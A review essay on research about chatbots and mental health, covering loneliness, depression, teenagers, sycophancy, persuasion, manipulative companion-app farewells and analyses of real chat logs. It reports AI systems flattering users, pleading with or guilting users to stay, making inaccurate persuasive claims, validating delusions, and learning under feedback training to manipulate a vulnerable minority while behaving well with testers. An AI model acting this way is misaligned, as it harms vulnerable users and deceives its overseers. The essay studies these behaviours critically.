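For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, the researchers asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months. Between 26%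 and 30% had done so at all. "Social purposes" included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, so many of these people may never have thought of a chatbot as a companion.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. They measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

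The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger, because the effect appears with both measures, while the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier depends on one question. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said she would not expect chatbot use to reshape someone's whole self-image, and that a subtler change in feelings of isolation is more likely. This is plausible, since a person can feel cut off for a few months without concluding that they have no friends. But a single question is an imprecise measure, and testing two outcomes gives researchers two chances to find an effect. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

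If both effects are real, loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other. The researchers tried to rule out one alternative explanation by asking about major life events, such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, though a slow falling-out with a close friend might still explain some of it.

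### Displacement of human contact

A chatbot could make someone lonelier by taking up time they would otherwise have spent with people, an effect psychologists call social displacement. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for it among American users of Character.AI, surveying 1,182 of them and then 439 of the same people about a year later. The surveys measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how readily they confided in them. The intensity score combined time spent with responses to statements about, for example, being sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, so it partly measured attachment.

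Intensive users tended to remain so. They also tended to use the chatbots more for companionship and confide in them more a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had done so at the start. Of the 331 people still using chatbots, 173 had described their relationship with them in terms of companionship in the first survey, and 217 in the second.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, after adjustment for their well-being a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the link between early use and later well-being was explained by continued use. Someone whose intensity of use was one SD above average at the start was predicted to be 0.42 SD above average a year later, and each SD of later intensity was associated with 0.08 SD lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about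 0.03 SD lower well-being. The equivalent figure was 0.02 SD for confiding in the chatbots and for companionship use, as judged from people's own descriptions.

These effects are very small. By a rough calculation from the published scores, 0.03 SD is about 0.04 points on the study's seven-point well-being scale. Apart from this indirect link, early use had no significant link with later well-being.

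The researchers then tested whether time with other people could explain the link. More involved users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less had lower well-being. This was another indirect effect, of about 0.02 SD for each of the three measures of use.

According to the paper's abstract, the links were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction", but its figures support a weaker claim. For intensity, the total association was about 0.08 SD, and in-person contact accounted for only about 0.02 SD of it. The remaining 0.06 SD was not statistically significant, though it may not be zero. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the remaining association was larger (0.11 SD) and significant. Less in-person contact may therefore explain part of the links, but probably not most of them.

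The timing of the questions is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, along with current well-being and chatbot use. Suppose a woman becomes depressed in the months before that survey, stops seeing her friends and spends her evenings on Character.AI. Her answers would look the same as if Character.AI had drawn her away from her friends and made her depressed. The researchers also simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start, so most of the evidence for the link comes from answers people gave at the same time.

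Only 37% of the original participants returned. Nearly 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so most of those who dropped out had not refused. But heavier users and happier people were less likely to come back. The study would overstate the harm of heavy use if heavy users who were doing well were especially likely to leave, and understate it if those who were struggling were. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for dropout, but it cannot fully account for differences they did not measure.

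Dropout also makes the raw averages misleading. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. Some of that fall must reflect which people returned for the second survey, and the study had no comparison group of people who did not use chatbots.

The randomised trials by Zhao and colleagues and by Fréget and colleagues provide better evidence of displacement, because people saw others more after giving up AI and less after adding daily personal conversations with it. AI can also encourage contact with other people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which people planned a difficult conversation with someone they knew. Those who prepared with AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who talked to AI about an unrelated topic.

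A chatbot also can't displace much human contact when someone has little to begin with. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness*, a survey of older adults in Guangzhou, China, found that those who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. Among these users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between AI companions and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, social network size and problematic use were more informative. One-time surveys like these cannot show that chatbots relieved anyone's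 loneliness, but they give reason to doubt that using chatbots for companionship affects everyone the same way.

### Depression and anxiety

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI use and mood. In April and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 20,847 adults, about 10% of whom used AI every day. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI once a day scored about one point higher than people who never used it. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression. If 26% of a comparison group had such symptoms, 29% higher odds would mean that about 31% of daily users had them.

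Daily users also reported more anxiety and irritability, and social media use did not explain the differences. Personal use of AI was linked to depression, but use for work or school was not. This could mean that emotional use carries more risk, or that unhappy people turn to AI for support. People who used AI several times a day scored no higher than those who used it once a day, though they might be expected to if AI use were causing the symptoms. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with depression leading to AI use.

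The same team then followed people over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), using surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. They compared people who used AI several times a week or more with infrequent users who otherwise resembled them. At follow-up, the frequent users' depression scores were 0.18 points lower than the infrequent users' scores, a difference that was not statistically significant.

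The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher, so an average harm as large as the one-point gap in the bigger survey looks unlikely, though that gap concerned daily users. The main weakness is that only 16% of people (3,109 of 19,099) returned for the follow-up. The researchers conclude that AI use is unlikely to make most American adults more depressed, but they do not rule out harm to vulnerable people. An average for all AI use could also hide opposite effects, because it combines people who draft emails with people who discuss a bereavement.

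*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found that overall use of generative AI was unrelated to depressive symptoms, but the results differed by purpose. Students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more. The link with more symptoms was a little stronger for writing help than for companionship, so emotional use cannot be the whole explanation. Students who are already struggling may be more likely to ask for help with essays.

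### Teenagers

Many young people use chatbots for emotional support without telling anyone. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of these users, about 43% did so at least monthly and 6% daily or almost daily, and 63.3% had told nobody.

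Almost 92% of those who had asked for such advice found it somewhat or very helpful, but McBain and colleagues point out that young people may be responding to flattery rather than to the quality of the advice. Use was more common among those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health (27.7%), so some young people seem to use chatbots alongside professional help rather than instead of it. The survey measured how many young people seek advice from chatbots, but not whether they felt better or worse afterwards.

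Displacement could matter more at this age because teenagers are still learning how to manage relationships. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes an argument that young people who avoid difficult conversations miss chances to develop skills that protect against depression and loneliness. Young participants gave examples such as asking a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner, or for homework help instead of contacting a classmate. The researchers also worry that teenagers who get instant replies and constant approval from a chatbot will expect the same from friends. Harm could plausibly occur in these ways, but the examples do not show how often it does.

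In their review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) call the longitudinal evidence on mood and anxiety in teenagers "especially limited". They describe one study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, partly because distressed teenagers used it to escape their feelings or find social connection. Dependence did not predict worse mental health later. As in Folk and Dunn's study of adults, the clearer finding is that distress comes before chatbot use. A teenager's growing reliance on a chatbot may therefore be a sign of existing distress, whether or not the chatbot adds to it.

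## Experiments on flattery, persuasion and emotional pressure

Trials and surveys can show whether people fare better or worse after weeks with a chatbot, but they seldom show which of its replies caused the change. In shorter experiments on influence, researchers vary one feature of a conversation, such as praise, an argument or a plea to stay, and measure what the person then believes or does.

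### Telling manipulation from persuasion

Three questions help separate manipulation from persuasion. Does the influence serve an aim the user cannot see? Does it exploit a weakness, such as guilt or loneliness? Does it bypass the user's reasoning by offering something false or nothing relevant to the decision? The last question matters most, because legitimate persuasion can also involve a hidden aim or play on emotion. A salesman on commission may hide his aim and still give a customer a sound reason to buy, and a doctor may frighten a patient with an accurate warning.

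*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws a similar line but defines manipulation as deliberate. This fits chatbots badly because a model can pick up a tactic that nobody chose. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a definition of dark patterns (designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense) that applies regardless of the designer's intent. Some legal definitions of manipulation also require significant harm, but a tactic can be manipulative even if it fails.

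Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to pay off a loan early, and it points out that the loan costs him 7% a year while his savings earn 3%. If he then repays the loan, the chatbot has persuaded him. Its aim was plain, it didn't exploit any weakness, and he could check the figures.

Undeserved praise is harder to classify. The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human answer on Reddit was that a park without bins expects visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The reply appeals to a common wish to think well of oneself, and the user cannot see whether training rewarded agreeable answers. But it also gives a reason, that parks usually have bins, which is weak but which the user is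 free to reject. The more the reply persuades through flattery rather than through that reason, the closer it comes to manipulation.

A third user says goodbye to a companion chatbot, which replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" This is manipulation on all three counts, because the company may gain from a longer conversation, the plea exploits guilt or politeness, and nothing in it bears on whether the user should leave. The claim of need is also false, as far as anyone knows.

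### Farewells in companion apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was over half among the most engaged users. An app can therefore often detect that someone is about to leave in time to respond.

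The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to these goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none.

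Flourish is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can politely let people leave. But Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, business model and characters, so its result cannot show why they did not do the same. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A melodramatic character may plead because its creator wrote it that way, although the company still decides what its product will allow.

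De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results alongside each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit.

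| Reply to the farewell | Share in the audit | Average time stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
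| Claims that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

The remaining 3% of manipulative replies in the audit ignored the goodbye. All five tactics in the experiment kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply. The most effective was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, after which people sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.2 after the neutral reply. The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, is therefore measured against a very low baseline. The largest gain in time spent chatting was 82 seconds.

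Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, as people told the chatbot off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, even though several of the replies seem designed to provoke guilt. Politeness appears to have mattered more. Among a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did so courteously or softened their exit. When one participant's chatbot wrote that it was afraid of being left alone, the participant reassured it that it had been "more than enough".

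The participants had no history with the chatbot, and the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. Guilt might work better on someone who has confided in the same character for a year. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, but that range is too narrow to show whether a long relationship makes a difference.

The crude tactics provoked most of the backlash. People who read the clinging or coercive replies were much more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The hint produced no significant backlash on any measure, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. It is also the hardest of the five to judge by the three questions, since friends say "one more thing" too. It is suspect because it withholds the information the user needs to decide whether to stay. Companies may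 respond to customer complaints by removing the pleading but keeping the hint, which is more effective.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Flattery can influence someone without any attempt to keep them in the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because on general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher, or about 87%.

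The models sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful acts. The rates for advice requests and harmful acts cover only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave such a reply to only about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests.

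Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how sycophantic replies affect people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right, a difference of one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about 10% lower, or half a point. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where this willingness was 21% lower in one experiment and 28% lower in the other.

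In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who discussed their own conflict with a chatbot that agreed with them rated its answers 9% higher in quality than people who used a critical version did. They also trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or unbiased, and people described the critical version that way about as often. Neither a colder style nor a label identifying the adviser as an AI weakened the effect on people's judgement, so telling users that they are talking to a machine is unlikely to protect them.

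The experiments measured intentions and did not check whether participants later apologised. A larger problem is that the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A difference between the groups could therefore arise because the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to apologise, because the critical one made them more willing, or both.

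### Harmful compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the persuasion researcher Ben Tappin builds on this point to argue that any claim of harm must compare the chatbot with what the user would realistically have done without it. Someone who has quarrelled with her brother would probably not have consulted a panel of strangers on Reddit or an AI primed to condemn her. She might have phoned a friend who took her side, or lain awake going over the argument. Compared with either of those, a sycophantic chatbot could be harmless or even helpful.

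The same reasoning applies beyond flattery. Tappin points to experiments in which people who used a chatbot ended up better informed than those who looked nothing up, but no better informed than those who searched the web. He accepts that the study in *Science* isolates the effect of varying sycophancy, but he objects to inferring from this that sycophantic chatbots harm their users.

Several later experiments test parts of the objection. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with live human advisers. Participants chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, chatted with another participant, or received no advice, then decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations and the human advisers in 47%, so the gap in sycophancy does not depend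 on Reddit users being argumentative.

The difference in flattery did not lead to a clear difference in donations. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study could have missed a moderate effect, since its results are consistent with the chatbot lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. One likely reason for the similarity is that the chatbot and the human advisers both suggested about £36 when they named a sum. When the same model was asked directly, with no user to accommodate, it gave away the full £97 every time.

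Maier and colleagues also found that people who considered their adviser more sycophantic considered it less manipulative. Surveys that ask people whether a chatbot has manipulated them may therefore miss flattery almost entirely. However, about a third of the people with human advisers didn't believe their adviser was human. The human advisers were also strangers, so the study doesn't show whether a spouse or close friend would flatter as much as a chatbot does.

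Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a larger experiment to test whether flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. People said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one that the researchers had made more sycophantic.

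The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to move people further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, most of the convergence disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than those who decided alone.

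The likely explanation is that a flattering reply also contains information. An investor who leans towards a risky fund may hear mostly praise for her boldness, but she also learns how much such funds can lose. If she expects a chatbot to be agreeable, she can discount the praise and still use the fact. Consistent with this, participants became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and their choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. Choices converged less among people who rarely used AI, perhaps because they did not discount the praise.

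A family quarrel involves fewer facts to learn, and the only account of it usually comes from the person asking. The best evidence on such conversations comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, but the result suggests that the condemning chatbot accounts for much of the gap in the *Science* experiments.

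In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than people who used a neutral one (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The researchers think that being understood without effort makes ordinary conversation seem less satisfying. They base this on an association between the drop in satisfaction and how close the chatbot came to the people in participants' lives.

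Tappin's objection therefore holds for the size of the effect reported in *Science*, which probably exaggerates what flattery does in ordinary life. But it does not show that flattery is harmless, because companies could offer a neutral chatbot, and the sycophantic one left people slightly worse off than a neutral one did. To answer Tappin fully, a trial would need to send some people in an ongoing dispute to the friend they would normally ask, and record who apologised.

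### How far chatbots can change people's minds

In persuasion experiments, researchers give a chatbot an opinion to promote. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

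The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by nearly 12 points on average, and GPT-4.5 moved it by 10 to 11. A ten-point effect would move someone from indifference (50) to mild agreement (60). Among participants who were followed up, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. These are shifts in stated opinion, and someone can move ten points on housing policy and still vote the same way.

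Part of this influence comes from the arguments themselves and doesn't require a conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by about seven points, compared with about ten for a conversation with it. Tappin, who helped lead the study, adds that the evidence is mixed on whether chatbots are more persuasive than video advertisements, and that far fewer people will discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes than will sit through a 30-second advertisement. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the same advantage over experts.

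Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalization and different styles of argument. Tailoring the conversation to the user's views and background added less than half a point of persuasion on average, which gives little support to fears that a chatbot will find each person's psychological weak spot. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points and worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

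The researchers checked 466,769 claims with the help of AI and professional fact-checkers and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A plausible reason is that a model that must keep producing facts soon reaches ones it is less likely to get right. When told to use information, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. If each claim took three minutes to check, a user would need over an hour to check a discussion that lasted about nine minutes.

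This complicates the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Presenting evidence appeals to the user's reason if the evidence is true. When some of it is invented, the user reasons carefully from false premises and cannot tell from the chatbot's tone that the evidence is false. Tappin notes that political advertisements also mislead people, so the chatbot may be no worse than what it replaces. But people may be less suspicious of a chatbot than of an advertisement.

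The Google DeepMind study tested manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, investment or food supplements without revealing its goal. For one group, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For a second group, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

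In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when the researchers told the model to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when they gave it only a hidden goal. Both versions changed policy opinions more than the cards did, and both made people more willing to sign a petition. But the version told to manipulate was not significantly more effective than the other.

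Results differed by subject. On investments, both versions changed more minds than the cards and led more people to stake part of a small bonus. The version told to manipulate outperformed the other only at strengthening views people already held. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than either alternative, while the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at reinforcing preferences. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. For ethical reasons, the funds and supplements were fictitious and the sums tiny, so Akbulut and colleagues could not observe how frightened people act with real savings.

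Counting manipulative phrases therefore doesn't reliably show how much a chatbot changes people's minds. The phrases still matter, because people can reasonably object to a chatbot using fear to push them into a decision, even if it doesn't work.

### How approval can teach manipulation

In these experiments, researchers told the models what to achieve. A model can also learn to manipulate without such instructions if training rewards it for users' approval. Training counts a thumbs-up whether or not the user had a good reason for it, so it can reinforce replies that happen to flatter or play on a fear.

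The model can also learn to treat users differently. For example, 98 of every 100 users who mention gambling might approve of a chatbot that urges caution, while the other two approve only if it encourages them to bet again. If each approval earns a point and each disapproval loses one, urging caution on everyone scores 96 and encouraging everyone scores −96. Encouraging only those two and urging caution on the rest scores 100, so training favours doing this if the chatbot can identify the two from what they type.

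In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else. This makes the problem easy to miss. If 2% of people are vulnerable, a random panel of 50 testers has about a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰).

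The users in that experiment were programs, some of which the researchers had made easy to exploit. Five months later, in April 2025, a similar weakness appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' clicks, that unintentionally flattered users, and later withdrew it. OpenAI said some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other test results looked good.

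The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that complaints arrived within days. A model that showed its worst behaviour only to a small minority could stay in use much longer, which should worry developers. There is no evidence that the GPT-4o update singled people out in this way.

Hackenburg and colleagues later found another unwanted side effect, in an experiment with real people. They trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, matching that of a much larger commercial model. The chatbot's claims also became less accurate, although the researchers had selected replies only for persuasiveness.

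### What companies stand to gain

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which tend to bring in more when people stay longer. A company that compares two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with longer conversations can end up with pleading farewells it never asked for or read. The audit does not show that advertising in particular causes manipulative farewells. Of the three apps that carried advertisements, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of these farewells, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used them.

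Advertising could also give a general assistant a new kind of hidden aim. If a user asks which running shoes suit a bad knee, the chatbot might present a recommendation that a shoe company has paid for as its own judgement. The user would have to know about the payment to decide how much to trust the advice. A labelled advertisement beside the answer would not interfere with the user's reasoning in this way.

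It is less certain whether competition rewards flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people judged their extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy. People seem to want a chatbot that is on their side, but only up to a point, and current models may already have reached it. If so, companies have little reason to make their chatbots either more or less flattering.

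## What records of real conversations show

Experiments on influence show what a chatbot can do to people, but only in situations that researchers set up. Records of real conversations show what chatbots and users write to each other in ordinary life, including exchanges that no researcher could ethically arrange, such as a chatbot agreeing with someone's delusion for weeks.

### How researchers study conversations

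Companies hold the most complete records, but there are too many for people to read. A small team at OpenAI reads disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Companies therefore use classifiers, programs that label messages or conversations, for example by whether they contain signs of suicidal intent. Many classifiers are language models that follow written instructions. Only a company's data can give rates for a whole product, but the company decides what counts as a sign, and outsiders cannot check the labels against private conversations. A classifier that sees one conversation at a time can also miss a pattern that spans several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can seem harmless alone but worrying alongside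 something the user wrote in an earlier chat.

Some users export their chat histories and donate them to researchers, who can then follow one person's conversations over months. These samples are small and unusual. People may withhold conversations they are ashamed of, and those who found a chatbot mildly useful have little reason to volunteer.

Researchers also collect public posts, often from Reddit, in which people describe their experiences with chatbots. Posts can cover events that a transcript leaves out, such as a failed attempt to stop using a chatbot. But they rarely include the whole conversation, so researchers have to rely on the writer's account of what the chatbot wrote. Each forum also attracts people with particular concerns.

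### ChatGPT users who show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. Platformer converted these rates into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025. The last column of the table applies the same rates to the 900 million users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

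| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week (800 million users) | People per week (900 million users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

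For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show signs from several rows.

The last column assumes that the rates have stayed the same. OpenAI gave no new rates in its updates of February and May 2026, and it had warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

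Rare signs are also hard to count accurately. If 500 out of a million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that detected 80% of them and wrongly flagged just 0.03% of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and about 300 by mistake. The resulting rate would be 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's, even though more than 40% of the flags would be wrong and 100 real cases would be missed. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false positives, but it gives no error rates for these estimates.

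Even a correctly flagged message is not enough for a diagnosis. A psychiatrist who suspected psychosis would ask how long the beliefs had lasted, whether the person had slept or taken drugs, and how they were coping with daily life. A message about stolen thoughts could come from someone with psychosis, someone in a brief panic or a novelist trying out dialogue. A person with psychosis might also never mention their symptoms to ChatGPT. Hospital records come closer to diagnoses, though they cover far fewer people.

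The rates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many of these users may already have been in distress. But its replies matter a great deal, because even if half of the suicide flags were false alarms, about 600,000 people a week were having conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgement

A conversation can also do harm when nobody is in crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find ones that could "disempower" users by leading them to false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the potential for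 disempowerment in the rest from none to severe. Software then grouped and summarised similar cases so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

A woman whose boyfriend has stopped answering her messages might talk to Claude about it. Claude could distort her view of reality by telling her that he is clearly a narcissist. She would be delegating a value judgement if she asked whether he deserves another chance and treated the answer as final, and delegating an action if she had Claude write a breakup message and sent it unchanged.

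Claude's replies had severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving value judgements and actions were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, the subject of about 40% of use. These rates are per conversation and are not comparable with OpenAI's rates per user per week, because one user may have many conversations in a week.

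The message Claude wrote may say exactly what the woman wanted to say, so a conversation with potential for harm may not have caused any. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for evidence that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to tell it. False alarms could instead make the measured rates too high, as they could in OpenAI's estimates.

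Claude most often encouraged false beliefs by validating what users already thought, and it rarely invented facts. In one group of conversations, it endorsed users' suspicions that they were under surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. Users typically asked for this validation and built on it. Most users who adopted a false belief showed no regret, but those who sent messages Claude had written often regretted it immediately.

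The risk was higher when users treated Claude as an authority, were attached to it, depended on it or were in a vulnerable state. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. However, one model judged both the user's state and the risk from the same transcript, so a dramatic tone may have raised both ratings.

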